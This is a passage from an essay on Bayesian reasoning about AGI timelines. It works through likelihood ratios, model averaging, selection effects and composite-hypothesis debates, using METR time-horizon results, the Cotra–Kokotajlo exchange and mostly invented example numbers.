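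Finally, METR's page covers only some public models. As of its May update, it had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. Results can also be slow to appear. In November, METR (2026) published observations about Claude Mythos 5.2 that dated from September 23, almost seven weeks earlier. They were based mainly on a different task and on information from Anthropic, so a forecaster watching only time horizons would have missed them.

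To get the likelihood of a report, one multiplies the probabilities of the steps that lead to it. Suppose the observation is that METR reports an 80% horizon above 100 hours by the end of June 2027, on its current tasks. Again the numbers are invented:

| Step | Short hypothesis | Long hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| The best AI really has a horizon above 100 hours | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| That AI is public, and METR publishes a score in time | 0.5 | 0.5 |
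| METR is still using the same tasks | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| The score comes out above 100 hours | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| All four | 0.216 | 0.072 |

The ratio is 3, the same as for the capability alone, because the last three steps are equally probable under both hypotheses and cancel. But a weaker AI might also score above 100 hours by luck. If the chance of that is 0.1, the other routes to the same report are:

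Short: 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.018

Long: 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.036

Adding these gives 0.234 and 0.108, so the ratio falls to about 2.2. Errors of this kind pull a ratio toward one because some of the high scores come from AI that isn't that good.

Secrecy can lower the likelihood ratio more. If AGI is close, companies may keep their best models for their own research. If the chance of a public model and a timely score is 0.3 under the short hypothesis and still 0.5 under the long one, the ratio drops to 1.3.

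### When only striking releases get noticed

So far the forecaster has chosen in advance what to measure. Most people instead hear about a release because it was striking, and then ask how much it should change their beliefs about timelines. They have observed that the most striking of many developments was at least this good, which may be very probable under both hypotheses.

Take 40 AI developments in a year, and suppose that each has a 10% chance of being striking under the short hypothesis and a 5% chance under the long one. For a development picked in advance, the ratio is 2. The chance of at least one striking development among the 40 is:

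Short: 1 − 0.90⁴⁰ ≈ 0.99

Long: 1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.87

The ratio is now only about 1.13, so someone who hears about one striking release and uses a ratio of 2 greatly overstates how strong the evidence is.

Counting recovers most of what was lost. If the forecaster follows all 40 developments and four turn out to be striking, the ratio is about 2.3. If only two do, it is about 0.5, which favors long timelines, even though that year also had two releases that people could get excited about. (This treats the developments as independent. Several strong scores from the same model are closer to one observation than to several.)

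A list written in advance should include tests that AI may well fail. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch's standard for its employees, including the two models at the top of its capabilities index. Someone who followed only the index would have seen two record scores and missed this failure. It is unclear how far the failure should move anyone toward long timelines, because AI also fails such a test in 2026 in many short-timeline worlds. A skeptic who collects only the failures would introduce the opposite bias.

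### Silence and missed milestones

Like a negative medical test, a missed milestone has its own likelihood ratio. With the invented numbers for Mythos Preview, a record still at 3 hours or less on May 11 would have had a ratio of 0.70 / 0.90, or about 0.78. Neither hypothesis made such fast progress likely, so its absence would have been weak evidence for the long hypothesis. Passing 3 hours by the end of the year had a ratio of only 1.2, but missing that milestone would have had a ratio of 0.04 / 0.20, which favors the long hypothesis by five to one.

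In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) treated a missed milestone as an observation. There had been reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant a 50% horizon of eight hours by then. GPT-5, which had just come out, had a horizon of a little over two hours. The doubling time had fallen from about 185 days in 2024 to about 135, so progress had sped up, but without the very large jump that those arguments allowed for.

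A commenter on tdo's post, β-redex, drew a stronger conclusion from GPT-5's 25-minute horizon at 80% success. One of the curves published with *AI 2027* put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025, and β-redex doubted that any model that year would come close. None did, and the record was still 1.5 hours the following April. Even Mythos Preview fell short of four hours. This counts heavily against that curve, but much less against AGI by 2030.

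The absence of a report is weaker evidence than a measured failure. In the 100-hour example, the public would hear nothing half of the time even if the AI existed, so the ratio for no such report by June 2027 is 0.766 / 0.892, or about 0.86. If the best AI were always public and METR always published on time, the ratio would be about 0.68. The same applies to evidence that companies hold back. For example, Anthropic redacted parts of METR's October assessment, and their absence is no sign that they were unimpressive.

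## How averaging moves the ratio toward one or away from it

Once a forecaster has described a release precisely, each model of progress can give it a probability. The likelihood under a date range is the average of those probabilities, with each model counting in proportion to its weight within that range:

P(E|H) = Σ P(E|M,H) × P(M|H)

The symbol Σ means "add this up for every model M". If hypothesis H is true and the list of models includes a catch-all, exactly one model on the list is right. The probability that M is right and E happens is then P(M|H) times P(E|M,H). These cases don't overlap and they cover every way E can happen, so the formula adds their probabilities to get P(E|H).

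The formula only works if the models exclude each other. For example, AI might speed up AI research while chips also run short. A forecaster who counted that world under both models would give it too much weight, so the forecaster needs to list it as a separate model or count it under only one of the two.

Kass and Raftery (1995), in *Bayes Factors*, describe the averaged likelihood as the probability of the data, calculated before any data came in. They mostly treat hypotheses that contain an unknown number, such as a growth rate, so they integrate instead of adding as in the formula above. They consider the need for weights both good and bad, because weights let researchers use other knowledge but are hard to choose when researchers know little.

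P(E|M,H) is the probability of the release if model M is right and AGI arrives in the range H. Once we know the model, the date often doesn't change this probability, so we can write P(E|M) instead. For instance, if growth runs short of inputs, the date of AGI depends largely on how much computing power AGI turns out to need, and that requirement doesn't affect a benchmark score in 2026. We can drop the date if someone who is certain of the model wouldn't change their forecast for the release after learning when AGI will arrive.

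### Two models, three date ranges

In the invented example, F is a model of fast progress and S a model of slow progress. Let E be a score of at least 70% on some hard benchmark. Its probability is 0.6 if F is right and 0.1 if S is right, whatever the date of AGI. With the weights calculated earlier, the likelihoods are:

| | Short | Middle | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| F's weight × 0.6 | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 |
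| S's weight × 0.1 | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 | 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 |
| Averaged likelihood | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

The likelihood ratio of short to long is 0.50 / 0.25 = 2.

Counting worlds gives the same answer. Of the 1,000 possible worlds, 250 have AGI by 2030, and the high score happens in 125 of them, or half. Another 500 have AGI after 2040 or never, and the high score happens in 125 of those, or a quarter. The high score is therefore twice as common in worlds with AGI by 2030.

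Comparing F directly with S gives 0.6 / 0.1 = 6, so averaging has moved the ratio a long way toward one. Kass and Raftery suggest treating a ratio between 3 and 20 as "positive" evidence and anything below 3 as "not worth more than a bare mention". By that standard, the score is positive evidence for fast progress over slow progress, but barely worth mentioning as evidence for short timelines over long ones.

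Averaging has also moved the ratio away from one. If F is right, the score has a probability of 0.6 in both the short and the long worlds, so the ratio is 1. The ratio is also 1 if S is right. Someone certain of either model would therefore learn nothing about the date of AGI from this score. The forecaster gets a ratio of 2 only because they don't know which model is right. A high score makes F more probable, and AGI tends to come earlier if F is right.

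How far the ratio moves depends on how differently the two date ranges divide their weight. The next table keeps F's weight within the short hypothesis at 0.8 and changes its weight within the long one:

| F's weight within long | Likelihood under long | Ratio of short to long |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 1.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 2 |
| 0.05 | 0.125 | 4 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 5 |

Picturing a typical advocate therefore inflates the ratio. It gave F weights of 0.95 and 0.05, which turn the same score into a ratio of 0.575 / 0.125 = 4.6, more than twice what the forecaster's own beliefs about F and S imply.

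### When the date does matter

In the AI Futures Project's model, the doubling time of coding uplift affects both the date of the Automated Coder and what AI can do next year, so the date does add something. Suppose F has a quick version and a slow version, each equally probable. The quick version gives the high score a probability of 0.8 and the slow version gives it 0.4, which still averages to 0.6. But quick growth tends to bring AGI sooner. If the quick version makes up 65% of F's short worlds and 30% of its long ones:

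P(E|F, short) = 0.65 × 0.8 + 0.35 × 0.4 = 0.66

P(E|F, long) = 0.30 × 0.8 + 0.70 × 0.4 = 0.52

Putting these into the averages raises the ratio of short to long from 2 to about 2.4. A forecaster who used 0.6 for both would have ignored some of the evidence. The forecaster can avoid this by listing the quick and slow versions as separate models, and by splitting models further until the date no longer changes how likely the development is within any of them.

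When the date matters, averaging can reverse the evidence. Suppose fast progress usually frightens governments into a very long pause, so that F has a weight of 0.3 within the short hypothesis but 0.6 within the long one. Suppose also that the high score is slightly more probable in each model's short worlds, at 0.66 against 0.52 for F and 0.12 against 0.08 for S. Under either model alone, the score favors short timelines. Averaged over both models, the score's probability is 0.282 for short timelines and 0.344 for long ones, a ratio of 0.82, which favors long timelines. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

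### Bounds that need no weights

People who can't agree on the weights may still agree on what the models predict, and that alone limits the ratio:

lowest likelihood in short / highest in long ≤ ratio ≤ highest in short / lowest in long

The weights within a hypothesis are never negative and add up to one, so replacing every model's likelihood with the highest one cannot lower the average, and makes it equal to that highest likelihood. The original average is therefore never above the highest likelihood and, by the same argument, never below the lowest. So the ratio is largest when its numerator is as high as possible and its denominator as low as possible, and smallest in the opposite case.

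In the running example, the ratio must lie between 0.1 / 0.6 and 0.6 / 0.1, or one sixth and 6. That range is too wide to show which timelines the score favors, but it does rule out some claims. Anyone who reports a ratio of 10 for this score must be using a model that isn't on the list, or different likelihoods for F and S.

The same idea helps with the catch-all, whose likelihood nobody knows. Its prior probability of 0.1 gave it a weight of about 4% within the short hypothesis and 15% within the long one. Its likelihood could be anything from 0 to 1 in each. With F and S as before, the short average is between 0.48 and 0.52, and the long average is between 0.21 and 0.36. The ratio is therefore between 1.3 and 2.5, so the score favors short over long timelines whatever the catch-all contains. A larger catch-all would not allow that conclusion. If models nobody had written down made up half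 of the long hypothesis, its likelihood could be well above 0.5.

### Short against everything else

To find how probable AGI by 2030 has become, one multiplies each prior probability by its likelihood and divides by the total:

| | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Probability after E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.357 |
| Middle | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.100 | 0.286 |
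| Long | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.357 |

The total is 0.35, which is also the overall probability of the score: 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1.

Short and long timelines are now equally probable, whereas long timelines used to be twice as probable as short ones. The middle hypothesis is also more probable than before, because it gained more probability from the long hypothesis than it lost to the short one.

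Someone who cares only about whether AGI arrives by 2030 needs to compare the short hypothesis with everything else. "Everything else" is another composite hypothesis, made of the middle one with a third of the weight and the long one with two thirds:

P(E|not short) = 1/3 × 0.40 + 2/3 × 0.25 = 0.30

The ratio for the short hypothesis against everything else is 0.50 / 0.30, or about 1.67. Applying the short-against-long ratio of 2 to the prior odds of 1:3 would give AGI by 2030 a probability of 40% instead of 36%. The error is small here, but it grows when the middle hypothesis has more of the probability. If the middle hypothesis had 0.6 and the long one 0.15, the ratio against everything else would be only about 1.35, although short against long would still be 2.

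### What a minority model can do

Very large ratios are fragile. Suppose every model that a forecaster has thought of gives some startling release a probability of 0.2 under the short hypothesis and 0.001 under the long one. The ratio is 200, which Kass and Raftery would call very strong evidence. Now suppose the forecaster has overlooked a model in which AI advances very fast for a few years and then stops short of AGI. It deserves 5% of the weight within the long hypothesis, and it gives the release a probability of 0.5:

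P(E|long) = 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.5 ≈ 0.026

ratio = 0.2 / 0.026 ≈ 8

A model that the forecaster considers 95% likely to be wrong, even if timelines are long, has removed almost all of the evidence. Smaller weights also matter:

| Weight of the overlooked model | Likelihood under long | Ratio of short to long |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0010 | 200 |
| 0.1% | 0.0015 | 133 |
| 1% | 0.0060 | 33 |
| 5% | 0.0260 | 8 |
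| 10% | 0.0509 | 4 |

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) applies the same formula to scientific reports on catastrophic risks. Suppose a report calculates a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster, which is the probability if its argument is sound. If the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and disaster has a one-in-a-thousand chance when it is, the overall probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. When a reported probability is already close to zero, nearly any alternative is higher, so a flaw is more likely to mean that the report understates the risk than that it overstates it.

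Their argument applies to a likelihood ratio because the small likelihood is in the denominator. It matters little when the likelihoods are moderate. In the running example, adding the same 5% model to the long hypothesis raises the likelihood of the high score from 0.25 to 0.26, which lowers the ratio only from 2 to 1.9.

Error rates collected by Ord and colleagues help show how small the weight of an overlooked model could reasonably be. One statistical estimate is that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them got as much scrutiny as papers in the top journals. In a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying. Models of AI progress have been tested far less than most published science, and they are meant to describe something that has never happened, so it is hard to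 see how a forecaster could be 99% sure that one of their written-down models is right. If at least 1% of the long hypothesis belongs to models that give a startling release a 50% chance, the hypothesis gives that release a likelihood of at least 0.005. The ratio then cannot exceed 200, even if the release was certain under the short hypothesis.

Minority models can create evidence too. Suppose all the familiar models give some development a probability of 0.01 under both hypotheses, so the ratio is 1. A forecaster then adds a model to the short hypothesis in which AI research becomes almost fully automated within a year. It has a weight of 5% and gives the development a probability of 0.5:

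P(E|short) = 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.0345

ratio = 0.0345 / 0.01 ≈ 3.5

When an observation is improbable under all the main models, the ratio can depend mostly on models that hardly anyone had taken seriously. The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic may have been such an observation. It was improbable even in the fastest version of the AI Futures Project's model.

Simulations can miss such models by chance. The simplest method that Kass and Raftery describe is to draw many sets of inputs in proportion to their weights, calculate the likelihood for each, and average the likelihoods. They warn that a few large values can dominate the result. Suppose someone simulates 1,000 long histories and an overlooked model has a weight of 0.1%. On average it will turn up once, but there is about a 37% chance that it won't turn up at all, in which case the estimated ratio would be 200. If it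 turned up twice, the estimate would be 100.

Someone with long timelines could abuse this by inventing a minority model after an embarrassing release, so it matters here too that the model and its weight come from earlier beliefs. After the startling release, the overlooked model makes up about 96% of the long hypothesis, because it gave the release a much higher probability than the rest did. Anyone who used it to weaken the evidence should therefore also expect AI to keep advancing very fast for a while, even if AGI is decades away.

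### Must useful assistants come first?

Ajeya Cotra and Daniel Kokotajlo disagreed about a case like this in the comments on the 2023 timelines dialogue by Habryka and colleagues. Looking back on 2024, Cotra said that AI had improved almost twice as fast as expected on software tasks that take people a few hours, but that people who weren't programmers were getting much less use out of it than expected. Cotra had thought that by the time AI could do half-hour coding tasks, there would be a product that could book flights, reserve restaurants and do simple shopping well enough to be worth using, but no such product had appeared.

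Cotra argued that she and Kokotajlo would probably both have taken working assistants in 2024 as some evidence for shorter timelines, so the absence of such assistants had to be some evidence for longer ones. The strength of that evidence depended on whether personal assistants had to arrive by 2024 for superintelligence to arrive by 2027. Cotra thought that many people strongly believed this and that Kokotajlo hardly believed it at all, and she described a position somewhere in the middle.

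The case for believing it is that products are usually slightly useful at first, then very useful, and only much later powerful enough to be dangerous. Kokotajlo instead expected AI to automate AI research while it was still too unreliable for most customers, and the resulting systems to then fix the reliability. Kokotajlo did expect useful assistants before superintelligence, but only by a year or two, reasoning that a company that had run a popular assistant for two years should be able to turn it into something that dramatically speeds up its own research. A 2021 scenario by Kokotajlo had the age of the AI assistant beginning in 2026.

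To put numbers on this, let the short hypothesis in this one example be superintelligence by the end of 2027. Divide it into worlds where assistants must come first, by 2024, and worlds where they needn't. Suppose the absence of assistants in 2024 has a probability of 0.2 in the "assistants first" worlds, and 0.8 in the other short worlds and under the long hypothesis. These likelihoods are invented, as are the weights, which only roughly follow Cotra's description of who believed what:

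| Weight of "assistants first" within short | Likelihood of absence under short | Ratio, assistants absent | Ratio if they had arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (many people) | 0.26 | 0.33 | 3.7 |
| 0.5 (Cotra) | 0.50 | 0.63 | 2.5 |
| 0.1 (Kokotajlo) | 0.74 | 0.93 | 1.3 |

Nobody in this exchange disputed what had happened in 2024. Even with the same facts and the same likelihoods inside each kind of world, the absence of assistants can be either fairly good evidence for long timelines or almost no evidence. The last column checks for consistency. Someone who would have treated a working assistant in 2024 as a major sign of superintelligence by 2027 can't also dismiss its absence.

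Cotra had observed faster benchmark progress as well as the absence of assistants, and wrote that if the assistants had come along with that progress, the two of them would have had the same timelines. Suppose the benchmark progress had a ratio of 3 for short over long and was independent of the assistants within each hypothesis. With Cotra's weight of 0.5, the two observations together have a ratio of 3 × 0.63 ≈ 1.9. If the assistants had arrived, the ratio would have been 3 × 2.5 = 7.5.

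Later events have mostly followed Kokotajlo's order. In 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which can use a web browser, and the newsletter Understanding AI tried it on everyday errands such as buying groceries. Coding agents grew much faster. Kokotajlo and colleagues report that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had annualized revenue of over $2.5 billion by early February 2026, nine months after its release. Cotra soon found that forecasts for software engineering made in mid-January 2026 were much too conservative. This is decent evidence that AI can become very valuable to programmers before it is much use to anyone else. It does not settle whether superintelligence can follow within two or three years of the first clumsy assistants, the question behind the disputed weight.

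A more direct test of the mechanism would be to observe, as Cotra suggests in Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, how well training on easily collected data, such as games and simulated environments, carries over to messier tasks like booking flights. If it carries over well, reliable assistants could appear suddenly and late, and their absence in any given year is little evidence about superintelligence. If it carries over badly, AI that is good at code may stay bad at errands, and perhaps at much else, for a long time.

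### Why repeated good news runs out

An observation changes the weights inside each hypothesis as well as the odds between them. After the 2024 result, someone who had given "assistants first" a weight of 0.5 within the short hypothesis should cut it to 0.2, because the absence of assistants was improbable in those worlds. If the likelihoods had been the same in 2025, another year without assistants would have had a ratio of 0.85 instead of 0.63.

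The rule for the new weights is Bayes' rule applied inside the hypothesis:

new weight = old weight × P(E|M,H) / P(E|H)

In the running example, the high score raises F's weight in both date ranges:

Short: 0.8 × 0.6 / 0.50 = 0.96

Long: 0.3 × 0.6 / 0.25 = 0.72

Now suppose that another high score comes in on an unrelated test. It again has a probability of 0.6 if F is right and 0.1 if S is right, and is independent of the earlier score once we know the model. Its likelihoods are 0.96 × 0.6 + 0.04 × 0.1 = 0.58 under the short hypothesis and 0.72 × 0.6 + 0.28 × 0.1 = 0.46 under the long one. The ratio is only 1.26, although the news is just as good as before. Further scores add even less:

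| High score | F's weight beforehand, short | F's weight beforehand, long | Ratio for this score | Ratio for all scores so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.300 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.960 | 0.720 | 1.26 | 2.52 |
| 3 | 0.993 | 0.939 | 1.05 | 2.64 |
| 4 | 0.999 | 0.989 | 1.01 | 2.66 |

A forecaster who forgot to change the weights would multiply four 2s together and get 16. Kass and Raftery explain why the slower calculation is right. The probability of a series of observations is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. The total likelihood therefore reflects how well a hypothesis predicted each observation from all the earlier ones. By the fourth score, high scores are almost as probable in long-timeline worlds as in short-timeline worlds, because nearly all the long-timeline worlds that are still plausible have fast progress.

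The total can never pass 0.8 / 0.3, or about 2.67. Compare what each model contributes to the two averages. F contributes 0.8 × P(E|F) to the short average and 0.3 × P(E|F) to the long one, so its short contribution is 2.67 times its long one. S contributes 0.2 × P(E|S) and 0.7 × P(E|S), so its short contribution is only 0.29 times its long one. A sum of such contributions can't have a ratio above the higher of these figures or below the lower. The argument holds for any observation, or any series of observations, as long as the date adds nothing once we know the model. In general:

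smallest P(M|short) / P(M|long) ≤ ratio ≤ largest P(M|short) / P(M|long)

This limit depends only on the weights, not on the likelihoods that set the earlier bounds, so it applies even to a score that would be a million times more probable under F than under S.

The ceiling exists because good news can at most make the forecaster certain of F. The forecaster would then hold F's own probabilities, a 40% chance that AGI arrives by 2030 and a 30% chance that it arrives after 2040 or never, and more high scores wouldn't change them. Bad news can shift the odds further in this example, multiplying the odds of long over short by up to 3.5, because S has such a small weight within the short hypothesis.

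The ratio can pass the ceiling only with evidence about something that affects the date within F. If F has quick and slow versions, as above, the quick version has a weight of 0.8 × 0.65 = 0.52 within the short hypothesis and 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 within the long one. Observations that single out the quick version can therefore push the ratio up to about 5.8. A measurement of how fast coding uplift doubles could do that, but another impressive score could not if it was equally likely under both versions. So a forecaster whose ratios keep hitting a ceiling may have learned all they can from benchmarks about the date of AGI, or their list of models may just be too coarse.

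### When an observation rules out a model

Some observations eliminate a model. One response is to delete it and scale up the weights of the others in proportion, so that they add to one again. Forum users argued over whether this is right after Kokotajlo wrote a post about how much computing power transformative AI would need. In the post, Kokotajlo imagined AI developers with a trillion times more computing power than in 2020 but only the ideas of 2020. He described five systems they could build, including one trained on every game in the Steam library and another that simulated evolution, and argued that such systems would probably transform the world.

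An earlier report by Cotra gave a 50% chance that this much computing power would be enough. A reader who found Kokotajlo's systems convincing might raise that to 80%. Kokotajlo thought that, other things being equal, such a reader should multiply the probability of every smaller requirement by the same factor, 1.6. Kokotajlo calculated that this would put the median date for transformative AI in the late 2030s.

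In *Review of "Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute"*, written with Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret, Adam found the systems worrying but questioned what they implied about the near future. In the discussion that followed, Adam asked why being shown how to make a product for a trillion dollars should make you more confident that a million is enough. Kokotajlo compared the problem to estimating how much steel a local bridge will need. If you have no idea, and then learn that the longest bridge in the world took 450,000 tons, you should rule out larger amounts and become more confident in all the smaller ones, not only those just below the limit.

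A commenter answered with a game in which two people toss fair coins, x and y. The score is 1 if x lands heads, 2 if x lands tails and y heads, and 3 if both land tails, so the probabilities are 50%, 25% and 25%. Then you see that y landed heads, which rules out a score of 3. Scaling up the other two probabilities in proportion gives 67% for a score of 1 and 33% for a score of 2. But x is still a fair coin, so the right answer is 50% for each. Kokotajlo pointed out that seeing y land heads also ruled out half of the ways to score 1, and that deleting the ruled-out cases and rescaling the rest gives the right answer once you list all four combinations of the coins.

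Both of them were right about the coins. *Updating Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) sets out the general rule, which earlier statisticians had proved. Scaling up the probabilities of the remaining possibilities in proportion is correct exactly when each of those possibilities made the observation equally probable. In the coin game, y lands heads half the time when the score is 1 and every time when the score is 2, so the condition fails. Grünwald and Halpern conclude that it holds rather rarely.

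The Monty Hall puzzle is their best-known example. A car is behind one of three doors, and you pick door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 to reveal a goat. If the car is behind door 2, the host had to open door 3, but if it is behind door 1, the host could have opened door 2 or door 3. If the host chooses at random in that case, the observation was twice as probable with the car behind door 2, so you should switch. Deleting door 3 and rescaling would give doors 1 and 2 an even chance each, because that method uses the fact that door 3 has no car but ignores how you learned it.

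Kokotajlo raised a similar point against the post's argument. Choosing to write about a trillion times more computing power, rather than a million times more, might suggest that a million wasn't enough. Kokotajlo had other reasons, but a reader who didn't know them could reasonably have treated the choice as a clue.

By the end, the argument was about likelihoods. The commenter believed that if transformative AI needed only slightly more computing power, the reason would be some surprise the post didn't cover, so the probability of the smallest requirements should rise less than proportionally. Kokotajlo thought it should rise more than proportionally, because an argument that a trillion times more computing power would be enough is almost as good an argument that a tenth of that would be, which makes requirements just below a trillion less plausible too. Neither position follows from the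 rule about rescaling, because each needs a claim about how probable such a convincing argument was under each possible requirement.

When an AI release refutes one model of progress, a forecaster also has to reweight the surviving models by how probable each made the release. Suppose the forecaster gives trend growth a probability of 0.3, growth that runs short of inputs 0.3, and missing abilities 0.4. A new AI then does something that the missing-abilities model had ruled out for this decade. The release had a probability of 0.6 under trend growth but 0.3 under the shortage model, because training such an AI takes so many chips. Multiplying by the priors gives 0.18 and 0.09, which rescale to 0.67 for trend growth and 0.33 for the shortage model. Rescaling the priors alone would have given each 0.5. The forecaster would have to update the models separately within the short and long hypotheses,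 because they start with different weights in each.

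## Averaging, taking the best model, or reporting a range

In the running example, averaging over the models gives the high benchmark score a likelihood ratio of 2 for short over long timelines. This ratio depends on how much weight each hypothesis gives the fast model F and the slow model S, which is partly a matter of opinion. Some statisticians avoid choosing weights by comparing only the best-fitting model in each hypothesis, which gives a ratio of 1 for the same score. Others don't settle on one set of weights and instead report the range of ratios that different weights give.

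### The law of likelihood

The philosopher Ian Hacking stated the law of likelihood in 1965. In the version that Zhang quotes, an observation is evidence for one hypothesis over another if the first hypothesis gives the observation a higher probability than the second does, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures the strength of the evidence. Richard Royall built an approach to statistics on this law and proposed treating a ratio above 8 as fairly strong evidence and a ratio of 32 as strong evidence.

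Royall wanted to separate what the data show from what anyone should believe or do. Prior probabilities belong to the question of belief, so his measure of evidence could not use them. That works for simple hypotheses, but the weights inside a composite hypothesis are prior probabilities for its parts. Bickel (2014), in *Model fusion and multiple testing in the likelihood paradigm*, says that avoiding the subjectivity of such weights was the main reason for restricting the law of likelihood to simple hypotheses.

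One exception is when all the models in a hypothesis give the observation the same probability, since every set of weights then produces the same average. Another is when every model in one hypothesis gives the observation a higher probability than every model in the other. The evidence then favors the first hypothesis, though it is unclear how strongly. Neither exception covers the running example, because both hypotheses include F and S, which give the score different probabilities. For Royall, the score would be evidence for F over S by a factor of 6, but the law of likelihood would not apply to short against long timelines.

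A Bayesian averages the likelihoods across models and calls the resulting ratio a Bayes factor. The best defense of this is that a forecaster needs the weights, which follow from how probable they think each model is and which dates it implies. Someone with no opinion on those questions can't connect a benchmark score to the date of AGI. The drawback is that forecasters with different priors get different ratios from the same AI release.

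### Taking the best-fitting model

Bickel (2012), in *The Strength of Statistical Evidence for Composite Hypotheses*, and Zhang both propose dividing the highest likelihood in one hypothesis by the highest in the other. Bickel presents this as a form of inference to the best explanation, in which we judge each hypothesis by the version of it that best explains the data.

In the trial where nine of 17 patients improved, the best-fitting success rate above 0.2 is 9/17, and Zhang gets a likelihood ratio of 91. The two sets of weights tried earlier gave 44 and 9. No weights could give more than 91 against a rate of exactly 0.2.

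Zhang derives the method from two axioms:

- If every model in hypothesis A makes the observation more probable than every model in B does, the observation supports A over B.
- If the observation supports some claim over B, it also supports anything that the claim implies over B.

Suppose the best model in A gives the observation a higher likelihood than the best model in B does. Then it gives the observation a higher likelihood than every model in B, so by the first axiom the observation supports that model over B. If that model is true, A is true, so by the second axiom the observation also supports A over B. The axioms determine only which hypothesis the observation supports, and Zhang adds the ratio of the two best models' likelihoods as a natural measure of how strong that support is.

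Averaging can favor a narrower claim over a broader one, even though the narrower claim can't be true unless the broader one is. In the running example, "AGI by 2030 through fast progress" gives the high score a probability of 0.6, while "AGI by 2030" gives it 0.5, so the score favors the narrower claim by a factor of 1.2. The best-model ratio never favors the narrower claim in this way, which Bickel counts as an advantage.

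The Bayesian reply is that a likelihood ratio measures a change in odds. The high score raises the narrow claim from 20% to 34% and the broad claim from 25% to 36%. The broad claim is still more probable because it includes the narrow one. Its odds rose by a smaller factor because it also includes the slow routes to AGI by 2030, which the score made less likely. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap distinguished how probable a hypothesis is from how much the evidence has raised its probability, and that distinction is enough to resolve the conflict.

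Bickel's 2014 paper answers this with a proof that the best-model ratio is the only measure that both respects implication and equals a change in odds for some set of prior weights. But the weights in the proof depend on the data, since the model that fitted best gets all the weight. F gets a weight of 1 in both hypotheses after a high score, and S does after a low score, which has a probability of 0.4 under F and 0.9 under S. Nobody could have held both sets of weights before the release.

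In practice, taking the best model can also prevent a timelines forecaster from ever updating on AI releases. After a high score, F is the best model in both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.6 = 1. After a low score, S is the best in both, so the ratio is 0.9 / 0.9 = 1. The ratio is 1 for every possible release whenever every model allows both early and late AGI and the AGI date doesn't help predict the release once we know the model.

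The best-model ratio can also depend on how finely someone divides the models. In the earlier version of F where the date mattered, the score had a probability of 0.66 in F's short worlds and 0.52 in its long ones, which gives a ratio of about 1.3. Splitting F into its quick and slow versions brings the ratio back to 1, because the quick version is the best model under both hypotheses. Averaging gives a ratio of 2.4 whether or not F is split.

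Chugg and colleagues point out another weakness, which is that best-model ratios from separate studies don't combine by multiplication. Suppose one hypothesis contains F and S, and its rival contains a single model that gives a high score a probability of 0.4. A high score comes in, followed by a low one on an unrelated test:

High score: 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, using F

Low score: 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, using S

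Both together: (0.6 × 0.4) / (0.4 × 0.6) = 1, using F

Multiplying the separate ratios gives 2.25, but only by switching models within the first hypothesis from one ratio to the next. A forecaster who takes the best model therefore has to recalculate from all the data after every release. Averaged ratios can be multiplied, as long as the forecaster updates the models' weights between releases.

The biostatistician Jeffrey Blume objected in 2002 that there is no unique way to handle composite hypotheses, since one could take the highest likelihood, the lowest or an average. Zhang answers that taking the lowest makes no sense, because even a hypothesis that is certain to be true would get a likelihood of zero if it included one model that gave the observation zero probability. Blume's *Likelihood and Composite Hypotheses* (2013) comments on a later paper by Zhang and a co-author. According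 to Bickel, Blume sees no need to give a composite hypothesis a strength of evidence at all, and thinks it is enough to report which models have likelihoods within some chosen factor of the highest.

For the high score, a factor of 5 would leave only F on the list, and a factor of 8 would leave both models. This fairly reports what the score shows about F and S, but it doesn't give a date for AGI. Anyone who has to plan for 2030 will still need to weight the models to get one.

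### Models invented to fit the release

Someone turns over the top card of a shuffled deck and finds the ace of diamonds. A normal deck gives that card a probability of 1/52 and a trick deck of 52 aces of diamonds gives it a probability of 1, so the law of likelihood favors the trick deck by a factor of 52. Mayo (2014) uses this example against Royall in *Breaking the (Royall) Law! (of likelihood) (C)*. Whatever card turns up, some trick deck matches it, so one would always find strong evidence against a normal deck.

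Royall accepts the likelihood ratio of 52. He thinks the card is strong evidence for that trick deck over a normal one, and that people stay unconvinced because trick decks are rare to begin with. In *The likelihood principle does not entail a 'sure thing'*, Lew (2015) defends likelihood methods against the similar charge that they always favor the hypothesis that whatever happened had to happen. In a comment under Mayo's post, Lew argued that likelihoods are only worth comparing between parameter values in the same statistical model, which would exclude a hypothesis made up to fit the observation.

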